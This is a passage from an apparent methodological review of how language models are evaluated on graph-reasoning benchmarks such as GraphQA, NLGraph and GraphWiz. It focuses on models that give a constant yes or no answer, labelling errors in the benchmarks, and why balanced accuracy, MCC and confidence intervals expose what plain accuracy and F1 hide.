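If the test graphs are the same, GraphWiz gets 61 more cycle questions right than a constant "yes" would, and GPT-4o-mini gets 47 more, so neither can be giving the same answer every time. But the scores are weak evidence of how well these models read graphs in general. GraphWiz counts the nodes correctly in only 13.0% of cases, although the count is about the simplest fact in the description. GPT-4o-mini counts them perfectly, yet on shortest paths it does no better than a fixed answer would. On the cycle task of NLGraph, the benchmark that preceded GraphQA, both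 models score 52.9%, which suggests that each gave a constant answer there.

Averages over several tasks make the baseline even harder to see. Hu and colleagues give GraphWiz an average of 30.3% over eight GraphQA tasks. The soft prompt, which has no access to the graphs, averages 28.0% on the same tasks. That is only about two points below GraphWiz, which was trained specially to solve graph problems, and well above GCoder, which averages 17.6%.

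Hu and colleagues list the best earlier result for each task, but one of these seems to be under the wrong task. All eight figures match those of the small transformer with 100,000 training examples, including the 98.0% listed under "connected nodes", the task of listing a node's neighbours. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* reports that figure for the yes-or-no reachability question, where a constant answer scores 83.8%. The 98.0% may therefore not be a fair comparison for GPT-4o-mini's 50.2% in the same column.

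The last row of the table matters most for current models. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, design an algorithm and write a program to compute the answer. This method scores 99.0% on the cycle check. Hu and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks are too easy and offer a new one with 239 problems from programming competitions, on which the same method scores 33.7%. Work from 2026 has also moved towards harder material, such as the graphs with more than 120 nodes described earlier. A current model that can run code should have no difficulty with a graph of 20 nodes, so a high score on the original cycle check would no longer be surprising.

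Newer benchmarks can still have lopsided questions. *G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains language models by trial and error on 50 graph tasks, using pieces of real-world networks instead of random graphs. It groups the cycle question with 13 other easy tasks, some with yes-or-no answers and some with numbers or lists. On this group, OpenAI's o3-mini averages 74.8%, GPT-4o-mini 76.2% and the larger G1 model 95.1%. A reader would need the baseline for each task to interpret these averages. The mix of answers also matters for training, because on questions with a single correct answer a model earns one point if it is right and none otherwise, so always giving the most common answer earns an average reward equal to that answer's share.

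### The labels in GraphWiz's own test

*GraphWiz* introduces its own test, with 400 questions for each of nine tasks, which has a similar baseline problem. For comparison, the paper reports scores for ordinary language models trained only on answers, without any reasoning. Mistral-7B and two sizes of LLaMA 2 all scored exactly 73.75% on the cycle task. On connectivity (the reachability question under another name), they scored 83.50%, 83.50% and 83.75%. The paper says it is unclear whether such results come from guessing or understanding. The identical cycle scores strongly suggest that all three models gave a constant answer, which would make 73.75% the majority baseline for that task.

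With two worked examples, GPT-4 scored 52.50% on cycles and 62.75% on connectivity, both below what was probably the score for always answering "yes". The best version of GraphWiz reached 94.75% on cycles, 21 points above the presumed baseline. This is good evidence that training on written-out reasoning taught the model something that training on bare answers had not.

Many labels may be wrong on one of the nine tasks, Hamilton path, which would make the always-"yes" baseline unreliable there. The task is to decide whether some route visits every node exactly once. Published scores range from 0.0% for GCoder to 81.5% for one version of GraphWiz, and they don't follow the models' general strength. Hu and colleagues found a mistake in the program that produced the answers.

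The program is supposed to try one route, back up when it gets stuck, and try another. But when it reaches a dead end, it returns the text "No path found", and the next line of code checks only whether it received anything. The program therefore treats the message as a finished result and stops searching, so in effect it tries a single route from the first node. If that route visits every node, the label is "yes", which is correct. Otherwise the label is "no", even if another route would visit every node.

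Hu and colleagues give an example with nodes 0 to 4 and the edges 0–1, 0–3, 0–4, 0–2, 1–3 and 3–4. Starting at node 0, the program goes to 1, then 3, then 4, and gets stuck before reaching node 2, so the label is "no". But the route 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 visits all five nodes, so the right answer is "yes".

All errors of this kind are false "no" answers, so they inflate the share of "no" answers. They raise the score of a model that always says "no" and lower the score of a model that solves the problem. They may also have affected training. To build their training set, the GraphWiz researchers kept only the GPT-4 reasoning that ended in the listed answer. Where that answer was a false "no", the filter would have discarded sound reasoning and kept mistaken reasoning.

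Hu and colleagues corrected the Hamilton-path questions before running their tests, but the results are still puzzling. GPT-4o-mini scores 68.0% when it answers directly and only 42.3% when it writes a program, although the same method gets 100% on NLGraph's Hamilton-path questions. Searching for a Hamilton path can take exponential time, and these graphs have up to 50 nodes, so some programs may have run out of time. Any errors left after the correction could also lower the program score. The cycle labels in GraphWiz's test appear to be sound, since two separate program-writing systems agree with all 400 of them.

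## Do language models really give the same answer whatever the graph?

Some models came close to giving the same answer every time. Google's PaLM 62B apparently answered "yes" to the cycle question more than nine times in ten, both for graphs with every possible edge and for simple lines of nodes. Overall accuracy can't reveal this, but it can be detected with tests where a model that always gives the same answer would score differently from one that checks the graph incorrectly. In those tests, models more often lean strongly towards one answer than give it every time, and the favoured answer changes with the model, the question and the wording.

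### Stars, paths and complete graphs

GraphQA's complete graphs, stars and paths are good tests of whether a model gives the same answer whatever the graph, because the correct cycle-check answer is the same for every graph of a given type. Fatemi and colleagues report PaLM 62B's cycle-check accuracy on each type, both zero-shot and with chain-of-thought examples.

| Graphs | Right answer | Zero-shot | Chain of thought |
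|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Always "yes" | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Scale-free | Depends on settings | 90.0 | 66.0 |
| Stochastic block model | Depends on settings | 86.5 | 65.8 |
| Erdős–Rényi | Mostly "yes" | 76.3 | 61.2 |
| Barabási–Albert | Depends on settings | 72.0 | 58.5 |
| Star | Always "no" | 8.1 | 21.3 |
| Path | Always "no" | 5.9 | 19.7 |
| All graphs | | 75.2 | 59.5 |

Paths are among the easiest graphs to read, yet the model was right about only one path in seventeen. Fatemi and colleagues explain that the model "has a strong prior towards graphs having cycles".

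The numbers support them. If every wrong reply was the opposite answer, PaLM 62B said "yes" to 91.7% of complete graphs, 91.9% of stars and 94.1% of paths, so the graph made almost no difference. Answering "yes" at random 92% of the time would score 77% or 78% on the Erdős–Rényi graphs, close to the model's 76.3%. This pattern doesn't show in the overall score of 75.2% because stars and paths make up only 200 of the 2,300 graphs.

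Still, the model did not always give the same answer, since about 8% of its replies on complete graphs were wrong. The percentages for the sets of 100 graphs look like averages over the nine encodings, because each matches a whole number of replies out of 900. The model may therefore have said "yes" every time with some encodings and less often with others.

The chain-of-thought examples included graphs with and without cycles. They raised accuracy by about 13 points on stars and 14 on paths, but lowered it by 22 points on complete graphs. The examples weakened the habit of answering "yes" but did not teach the model to look for cycles, which should have improved its accuracy on stars and paths without reducing it on complete graphs. When complete graphs are given the same weight as stars and paths together, average accuracy fell from 49% to 45%. Guessing would score 50% on this measure,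 regardless of how often the guess was "yes".

PaLM 62B tended to answer "yes" on one question but "no" on the edge question. For a complete graph, the right answer to the edge question is always "yes", but the model was right only 19.8% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it treats two nodes as unconnected by default.

### Three scores of exactly 50%

Half of the graphs in NLGraph's cycle task contain a cycle, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 50.00% zero-shot at each difficulty level, which is exactly 75 of the 150 easy questions, 300 of the 600 medium ones and 200 of the 400 hard ones.

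Random guessing also averages 50%, but it would rarely produce these results. A fair coin lands heads on exactly half its tosses in 6.5% of runs of 150 tosses, 3.3% of runs of 600 and 4.0% of runs of 400. All three would happen together about once in 12,000 attempts. A constant answer always scores exactly 50%, so it is by far the simplest explanation, although we can't tell from the scores whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

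With four solved examples in the prompt, the same model scored 80% on the easy questions, 70% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. A guesser's score on 600 questions would vary by about two points by chance, so a score of 70% means the answers now depended to some extent on the graphs. The model need not have traced routes, because relying on any feature of the text that tends to accompany cycles would also raise the score.

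Examples don't always have this effect. The related model code-davinci-002 scored 58.00%, 50.00% and 49.75% with examples. The last two figures are 300 out of 600 and 199 out of 400, so it probably kept giving one answer for all or nearly all of the larger graphs. With worked reasoning in the examples, it scored 66.83% and 69.00% on those two sets.

Written reasoning can also hide a default "yes". The paper prints replies from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to two cycle questions, with worked examples in the prompt. One graph has no cycle, with eight nodes and the edges 0–1, 0–3, 1–2, 1–5, 2–4, 5–6 and 5–7. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" and described a cycle that uses 0–4 and 1–3, two edges that aren't in the graph. GPT-4 also answered "yes", but the edges it listed, 0–1, 1–2 and 2–4, only form a path from 0 to 4. The other graph does contain a cycle. GPT-4 identified it correctly, while GPT-3.5-turbo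 again invented two edges and was right by luck. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

### How a slight lean becomes a constant answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In most of these experiments the researchers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. A model that gives "yes" 55% and "no" 45% for every graph will then answer "yes" every time, so even a slight preference can produce a constant answer.

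A model that always gives the same answer may still have learned something from the graph. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 40% when there is a cycle and 20% when there is none. It always answers "no", but its probabilities separate the two kinds of graph perfectly.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use this to correct response bias. They take about 100 questions with equally many "yes" and "no" answers, and average the model's log-probability for each word over them. On new questions they subtract these averages, so the corrected answer is "yes" if

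log P(yes) − average log P(yes) > log P(no) − average log P(no).

They tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on four balanced sets of yes-or-no questions and found a moderate lean towards "no". The most striking case was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the same answer to about 91% of a set of short reading puzzles and scored 59.0%. The correction raised its score to 87.9%, so the model could already solve most of the puzzles, but its habit of giving the same answer had hidden this. On a set about everyday knowledge, the correction removed nearly all of the lean but raised the score only from 65.9% to 72.5%, so habit was a smaller part of the problem there.

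None of the four sets contains graph questions, so this work doesn't show whether PaLM 62B could detect cycles to some degree despite answering "yes". The correction could even lower a score on GraphQA's skewed test. A model that always answers "yes" and can't detect cycles at all would fall from 83% to about 50%. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

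### Where the habit comes from

A model's lean toward one answer can come from its original training, from the examples in the prompt, or from further training on the task. Each source has a different remedy.

A zero-shot prompt contains no answers to copy, so a model's bias towards one answer probably comes from its original training and the wording of the question. PaLM 62B's bias towards cycles and the three scores of 50% are zero-shot results. Adding examples to the prompt can reduce such a bias, as it did for text-davinci-003, or replace it with a different one.

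Examples can also bias a model towards whichever answer is most common among them, as Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*. They asked Qwen3.5-27B to judge whether steps in a piece of reasoning were correct, using examples of which 77.36% were labelled "correct". Its accuracy was 84.85%, but the average of its scores on correct and incorrect steps was only 69.07%. If the test questions had the same mix as the examples, it recognised about 98% of the correct steps but only 40% of the incorrect ones. A separate prediction program, given the same unbalanced examples, raised that average by 14.51 points across five such tasks and four language models, which shows that the models weren't using all the information in the examples.

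The main GraphQA experiment may have had this problem. Its examples came from the same generator as its questions, so about four in five would have had the answer "yes" unless someone balanced them. That would fit the rise of Flan-PaLM 2 XXS from 20.8% to 82.6%. But PaLM 62B fell from 76.0% to 37.4% with a few-shot prompt, so the mix of labels can't be the only cause. Running the test again with mostly "no" examples would show how much of the effect comes from the mix.

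Further training on skewed labels produces a constant answer most directly. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. If the model can't use the graph, the average penalty per question is

−[p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)],

where p is the share of "yes" labels and s is the probability that the model gives to "yes". This is smallest when s = p. With 83% "yes" labels the model settles on a probability of 83%, and at temperature zero it answers "yes" every time. The soft prompt that never saw a graph and the GCN that stopped at 83.2% both fit this pattern. New examples in the prompt may not undo such training, whereas a balanced training set removes the incentive.

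### "Yes" on some questions, "no" on others

Researchers who looked for a general preference have found both kinds. Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024), in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, report what they call a positive response bias. They gave five models ten kinds of graph problem, with ten questions per setting, and wrote each graph as a table of numbers showing which nodes are linked. One kind of problem uses a grid whose connections run in one direction only, with no route from start to finish, so the correct answer is that there is no path. On the smaller grids, without examples, GPT-4 gave that answer three times out of ten, Llama 2 once, and GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 never.

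The wording of the question may explain part of this lean. The standard prompt, "What is the shortest path from node A to node J?", implies that a path exists. GPT-4 was right six times out of ten with chain-of-thought prompting, but only three times when told to list and compare all possible paths. Ten questions is also a very small sample. Llama 2's score rose from one to eight with one example in the prompt, then fell to zero with three.

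The study also includes a true-or-false task on whether some route uses every edge exactly once, with a balance of valid and invalid cases. Without examples, the models got between three and six out of ten right, which random guessing could easily produce. Agrawal and colleagues also read the replies and found that they were mostly positive, which is better evidence that the models tend to give the same answer whatever the graph.

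Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to lean towards "yes", because people tend to agree with survey statements. He tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, comparing neutral questions, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", with yes-or-no versions, such as whether the clause is valid. In English, models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it was worded as "no". GPT-4o, for instance, chose it 37% of the time under the neutral wording and 63% of the time under the yes-or-no wording.

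A preference for disagreeing does not explain this. When the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", answering "no" meant that the clause was valid. Four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. The results for German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and all the texts were legal. The same comparison would be easy to run on graphs by asking whether a graph is "cyclic" or "acyclic" instead of whether it has a cycle.

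The direction of the bias can change even for a single model. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes 15 models that had to say whether a medical text contains an error. Qwen 3 8B reported errors in 36% of cases on Chinese data and 69% on Japanese data. On at least one dataset, seven of the models leaned towards "yes" with a neutral prompt and "no" with one that asked for caution.

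Bhatt and Ivanova found the same instability when they reused their corrections. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original benefit. Only 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt style. So PaLM 62B's tendency to answer "yes" is weak evidence of how a different model, or even the same model with a reworded question, would answer the cycle check.

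### Newer models

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) comes closest to showing a model giving the same answer whatever the graph. The researchers asked three models, at temperature zero, whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. They used 400 pairs that are not isomorphic and 400 pairs in which the second graph is a renamed copy of the first, and they wrote the graphs in three different ways.

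Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified every non-isomorphic pair in every condition, but it identified at most one of the 400 renamed copies. GPT-4o-mini's results were almost identical without detailed instructions. A longer prompt explaining that node names are arbitrary raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the copies to between 11% and 18% but did not improve Gemini's. Llama 3.3 70B's results varied more, and it identified at most 39.2% of the copies.

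Two explanations fit these results equally well. The models may say "not isomorphic" regardless of the input, or they may compare the two descriptions and say it whenever they differ. The descriptions almost always differ in this test, so both explanations predict the same answers. Showing the models two identical descriptions would distinguish between them, but Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this. They also did not test any reasoning mode, and their detailed prompt allowed only a label as the reply.

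Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can also favor one answer. *RELIC* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a string of symbols belongs to an artificial language defined in the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were more accurate on strings that don't belong than on strings that do, and so was GPT-4.1. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano showed the opposite pattern, and they answered "yes" nearly every time for strings of 50 symbols. The task involves no graphs, though, and these models are no longer the latest, so the results are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would handle the cycle check.

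### Replies without a readable answer

Some apparent leanings toward one answer are formatting failures, such as PaLM 2 XS's scores of exactly 0%. A marking program counts a reply as wrong if it finds neither "yes" nor "no" in it. Always answering "no" would score 16.8% on the 500 test graphs, and no other way of guessing would score lower on average.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for other low scores. Let r be the share of replies that the program can read, and let q be the share of "yes" among those. A model that ignores the graph then scores, on average,

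r[0.832q + 0.168(1 − q)],

which is at least 0.168r. A score far below 16.8% therefore suggests that r is small. With the encoding that uses names from *Game of Thrones*, PaLM 2 S scored 75.0% zero-shot and 0.2% when Fatemi and colleagues told it to think step by step. Hardly any of those replies can have contained a recognisable answer. Its score on node degree fell from 36.4% to zero at the same time, which no preference for "yes" or "no" could cause, because the answer there is a number.

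Scores above 16.8% are ambiguous. PaLM 62B averaged 32.3% with the step-by-step prompt. It would get that score by answering "no" to 77% of the questions and "yes" to the rest, or by answering "yes" to 39% and giving replies the program could not read to the others. Telling these cases apart would require the replies themselves or a separate count of the unreadable ones.

Agrawal and colleagues read the replies by hand and found that on some problems Llama 2 and PaLM 2 described an algorithm instead of giving a solution, and that PaLM 2 answered longer prompts with a statement that it could not help.

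Models that fail in different ways can get the same score. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to verify statements about pictures of flowcharts. ShareGPT4V-7B called every statement correct, while Qwen-Chat-VL sometimes replied "Unknown", yet both scored 50.48%. If the marking counted "Unknown" as wrong, Qwen-Chat-VL must have done better than chance on the rest.

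Newer models more reliably give a usable answer when the prompt asks for a single word. Of roughly 153,000 yes-or-no replies that Braun processed, all but 369 began with "yes" or "no". Where many replies lack an answer, researchers can still calculate the range of possible scores. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of true-or-false logic problems, had a total for the replies without an answer but no record of which questions they belonged to. It therefore gives the highest and lowest scores possible across every way of dividing those replies between true and false statements. On four sets of problems, the ranking of the two methods it compares was the same at both extremes.

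## Which measures expose a constant answer?

Any measure that scores graphs with cycles separately from graphs without them exposes a constant answer. A model that always answers "yes" gets every cyclic graph right and every acyclic graph wrong. Accuracy combines the two results, so it can still be high if a large majority of the graphs are cyclic. Balanced accuracy and several related measures avoid this problem, but the popular F1 score does not.

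### Four counts

Each answer to a yes-or-no question falls into one of four groups. A confusion matrix is a table of these groups, shown here with "yes" as the positive answer.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Graph has a cycle | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Graph has no cycle | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Suppose that 82 of 100 graphs have a cycle. A model that always answers "yes" gets 82 true positives and 18 false positives. Another model examines the graphs but makes mistakes, recognising 67 of the 82 cyclic graphs and 15 of the 18 acyclic ones. Both have an accuracy of 82%.

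Per-class recall, the share of each row that the model gets right, separates the two:

recall on "yes" = TP/(TP + FN), recall on "no" = TN/(TN + FP).

The constant answer has recalls of 100% and 0%, and the imperfect reader has 82% and 83%. Most other measures combine the counts behind these recalls into a single number, which makes models easier to rank.

| Measure | Formula | Always "yes" | Imperfect reader |
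|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/n | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall on "yes" + recall on "no")/2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Youden's J | recall on "yes" + recall on "no" − 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ) | 0 | 0.52 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0 by convention | 0.55 |
| F1, "yes" as positive | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
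| F1, "no" as positive | 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.63 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Youden's J has a simple interpretation, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use to choose between AI models that grade other models. Applied to graphs, it goes like this. If a share x of the graphs have cycles, the model's share of "yes" answers is

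y = (recall on "yes")·x + (1 − recall on "no")·(1 − x).

Plotted against the share of cyclic graphs, a model's rate of "yes" answers is a straight line with slope J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the share of cyclic graphs rises from 50% to 82%, a model that reads the graphs imperfectly, with a J of about 0.65, answers "yes" about 21 points more often. A model that always gives the same answer has a J of 0, so its rate stays the same. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks models in the same order as J.

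Kappa subtracts Pₑ, the accuracy expected if the model gave the same numbers of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them to questions at random. If 82% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has Pₑ = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.82. This equals its actual accuracy, so its kappa is zero.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true answers and the given ones, coded as 1 and 0. A constant answer doesn't vary, so the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify setting the MCC to 0 in this case by replacing the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and showing that the coefficient tends to zero as that number shrinks. They also give an example of a nearly constant answer, in which a program labels 99 of 100 patients sick when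 91 are sick and 9 are healthy. The one patient it labels healthy is actually sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

J, kappa and the MCC agree on the constant answer because all three are multiples of TP·TN − FP·FN. The formulas in Delgado and Tibau (2019), *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show this for kappa and the MCC, and it is also true of J. TP·TN − FP·FN is zero exactly when the model's rate of "yes" answers is the same for cyclic and acyclic graphs, so any of the three measures will expose a model that ignores the graph.

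### How F1 hides it

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so failing on every acyclic graph lowers F1 only slightly when there are few of them. Always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.90. The imperfect reader scores 0.88, which is lower than the model that ignores the graphs.

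If the question were "Is this graph acyclic?", the labels would swap, the same constant answer would become "no" to every question, and its F1 would fall to 0. Readers therefore can't interpret an F1 score without knowing which answer counted as positive.

Macro-averaged F1 avoids this by averaging the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used it for a test of whether one text supports another, because the labels in its datasets were unbalanced. When 82% of the labels are "yes", always answering "yes" scores only 0.45. However, random guessing has no fixed score. With the same labels, tossing a coin scores about 0.44, and answering "yes" at random 82% of the time scores 0.50.

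Scores near 0.5 can also be hard to interpret. On one of the ten datasets that Sanyal and colleagues used, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the human volunteers all scored 0.48. Giving the same answer to every question would produce that score if 92% of the labels matched the answer. A careful reader with 92% recall would also score 0.48 if all the labels were the same, because the F1 for the missing label would be zero. Reporting recall for each label, with the number of questions behind it, would distinguish these two cases.

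### Balanced accuracy or correlation?

Researchers disagree about which of the remaining measures is best. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on how common each answer is. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) take the opposite view in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. A model with 90% recall on both kinds of graph illustrates the difference.

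| Graphs with a cycle | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 82% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 96% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The model distinguishes cyclic from acyclic graphs equally well in all three rows, but how far a user can trust its rarer answer varies. With 96% cyclic graphs, only 27% of its "no" answers are right, because its mistakes on the many cyclic graphs outnumber the few acyclic graphs. Unlike balanced accuracy, the MCC takes this into account. Balanced accuracy still seems the better choice for finding out whether a model uses the graph at all, since its value does not change with the generator's settings.

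Balanced accuracy and the MCC can both mislead when one answer is very rare. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, argues that balanced accuracy then gives the rare answer too much weight. In a test of 500 graphs with 20 acyclic ones, each acyclic graph moves the score by 2.5 points. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds that as one answer becomes rarer, the cut-off for predicting it that gives the best MCC, kappa or F1 can become extremely high. Tuning for a high MCC can therefore favour a model that almost never gives the rare answer.

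Kappa's chance correction also depends on the model's own mix of answers, and Delgado and Tibau show that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa on the same data.

### PaLM 62B's balanced accuracy

Papers on graph reasoning rarely report the four counts, but Fatemi and colleagues give enough information to reconstruct them for complete graphs, stars and paths, where the generator fixes the answer. If the percentages cover 100 graphs of each kind in nine encodings, PaLM 62B's zero-shot counts are as follows.

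| Graphs | Replies | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 900 | 825 | 91.7% |
| Stars and paths | 1,800 | 126 | 7.0% |

On these three kinds of graph, balanced accuracy is about 49% and J is −0.01. Plain accuracy on them would be 35%, because two thirds of them are acyclic, while the reported accuracy over all seven kinds is 75.2%. Changing only the mix of graphs can therefore move the same model's accuracy by 40 points.

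The 49% applies only to these three kinds of graph. For the other four, the paper gives a single accuracy figure for cyclic and acyclic graphs together. The three kinds are also extreme cases. A complete graph with 20 nodes has 190 edges and a star has 19, so a model could separate most of them by the length of the description. High balanced accuracy here would therefore be weak evidence of reasoning, but a score of 49% means that the model's answers did not reflect even this difference.

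A model that gives the same answer for every graph may still have information about cycles, because its probabilities can separate cyclic graphs from acyclic ones. Researchers who have the probabilities can measure this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random cyclic graph gets a higher probability of "yes" than a random acyclic one. It is 100% if the separation is perfect.

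### What accuracy alone guarantees

Hu and colleagues compare methods by accuracy alone, as many papers do. If the majority share is known, a reader can still work out a minimum for recall on the rarer answer. Let π be the majority share, R the recall on the majority answer and r the recall on the minority answer. Accuracy is then

a = πR + (1 − π)r.

Since R can't exceed 1, it follows that

r ≥ (a − π)/(1 − π).

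Recall on the minority answer is lowest when every mistake falls on that answer. With π = 0.82, GPT-4o-mini's 92.6% accuracy on the cycle check means its recall on acyclic graphs could be as low as about 59%. For GraphToken, with 95.6% accuracy, the minimum is about 76%. If 83.2% of the test graphs have a cycle, as seems likely, these minimums fall to 56% and 74%.

The true recall on acyclic graphs may be much higher. If all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were on cyclic graphs, it recognised every acyclic graph and 91% of the cyclic ones. Its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 95%. An accuracy at or below the majority share does not guarantee that a model got any of the minority cases right.

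When a test's labels are more evenly balanced, the same accuracy guarantees a higher recall on the minority class. The best version of GraphWiz scored 94.75% on its own cycle questions, where the majority share is probably 73.75%. If so, its recall on acyclic graphs is at least 80%, which is a higher minimum than GraphToken's higher score guarantees on GraphQA.

### How precise is the minority recall?

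Even a paper that reports recall on acyclic graphs may not measure it precisely, because it rests on few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% margin of error on a share s measured with n questions:

1.96 × √[s(1 − s)/n].

A test of 500 GraphQA questions contains about 90 acyclic graphs, so recall on them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way if it is near 50%, and about 6 points if it is near 90%. The margin on an overall accuracy of 92.6% is only 2.3 points. A test would need about 384 acyclic graphs, or roughly 2,100 questions with GraphQA's mix, to keep the margin on acyclic recall within 5 points whatever the recall is.

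The formula also fails for a constant answer, the case that matters most here. Always answering "yes" gets 0 of the 90 acyclic graphs right, and with s = 0 the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the recall were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the formula for this and show in simulations that its 95% intervals are too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For 0 out of 90, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 4%.

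Asking about the same graph in different words adds less information than asking about a new graph. Nine encodings of 500 graphs produce 4,500 replies, but only about 90 of the graphs are acyclic. If a model's nine replies about each graph always agree, the true margin of error is three times what the formula gives for 4,500 independent questions. Miller recommends a correction for related questions, which roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Researchers can make a similar correction by repeatedly resampling whole graphs with all their encodings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

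The same caution applies to PaLM 62B's results on stars and paths. The 100 stars come in at most 16 sizes, and two stars of the same size differ only in how their nodes are labelled.

### Testing a model against the constant answer

The fairest comparison with always answering "yes" uses the same questions for both. Miller recommends this for any two models, because it removes the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Against a constant "yes", the calculation is short. The model gains a point for each acyclic graph that it recognises and loses one for each cyclic graph that it gets wrong, so its lead in accuracy is

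(TN − FN)/n.

If neither method is really better, gains and losses are equally likely, like heads and tails. The lead is then larger than chance would normally produce if

(TN − FN)/√(TN + FN)

is above about 1.96. For small counts, an exact coin-toss calculation is better.

Accuracy alone is sometimes enough to apply the test. If GPT-4o-mini answered the same 500 questions as the earlier models, it got 47 more right than answering "yes" every time would. It can gain only on the 84 acyclic graphs, where "yes" is wrong, so it has at most 84 gains and 37 losses. The ratio is therefore at least 47/√(84 + 37), or about 4.3, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

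A small lead is harder to judge. PaLM 2 XXS got six more questions right than the constant answer when the friendship encoding used varied relationships. The published accuracy is consistent with six gains and no losses, in which case chance would produce a lead or deficit that large only about 3% of the time. It is also consistent with 20 gains and 14 losses, in which case chance would do so more than 30% of the time.

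A model can use the graph without beating the constant answer. The imperfect reader in the first example has 15 gains and 15 losses, so it ties with always answering "yes", although its answers clearly depend on the graphs. The chi-squared statistic, which equals n times the square of the MCC, tests for this dependence. It is about 30 for the imperfect reader, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, and zero for a constant answer.

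Software can do most of this from a table of results for each question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that computes paired differences and their confidence intervals, and a researcher could enter the constant answer as one more model. Chandrahas used the library on nine models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks could be due to chance. The library also corrects for making many comparisons, which matters for GraphQA because nine encodings and five prompts make 45 comparisons for each model. With a 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences.

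### When plain accuracy is the right measure

Plain accuracy is a reasonable measure if the test has the same mix of answers that users will meet and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, because it is then the share of users' questions that the model will get right. Balanced accuracy is less practical here. If 82% of the graphs are cyclic, it counts each acyclic graph about 4.6 times as heavily as a cyclic one. A constant answer may even be the best tool available. If 96% of graphs have a cycle, always answering "yes" is right more often than a model with 90% recall on both cyclic and acyclic graphs.

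The GraphQA cycle check doesn't meet the first condition. Its 82% reflects how a program draws random graphs, not which graphs people ask about. Someone checking project plans for circular dependencies, for instance, would hope to find that nearly all of them have no cycle. One kind of mistake may also be more serious than the other. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) makes the general point that accuracy counts both mistakes equally, although missing the rare case is often worse.

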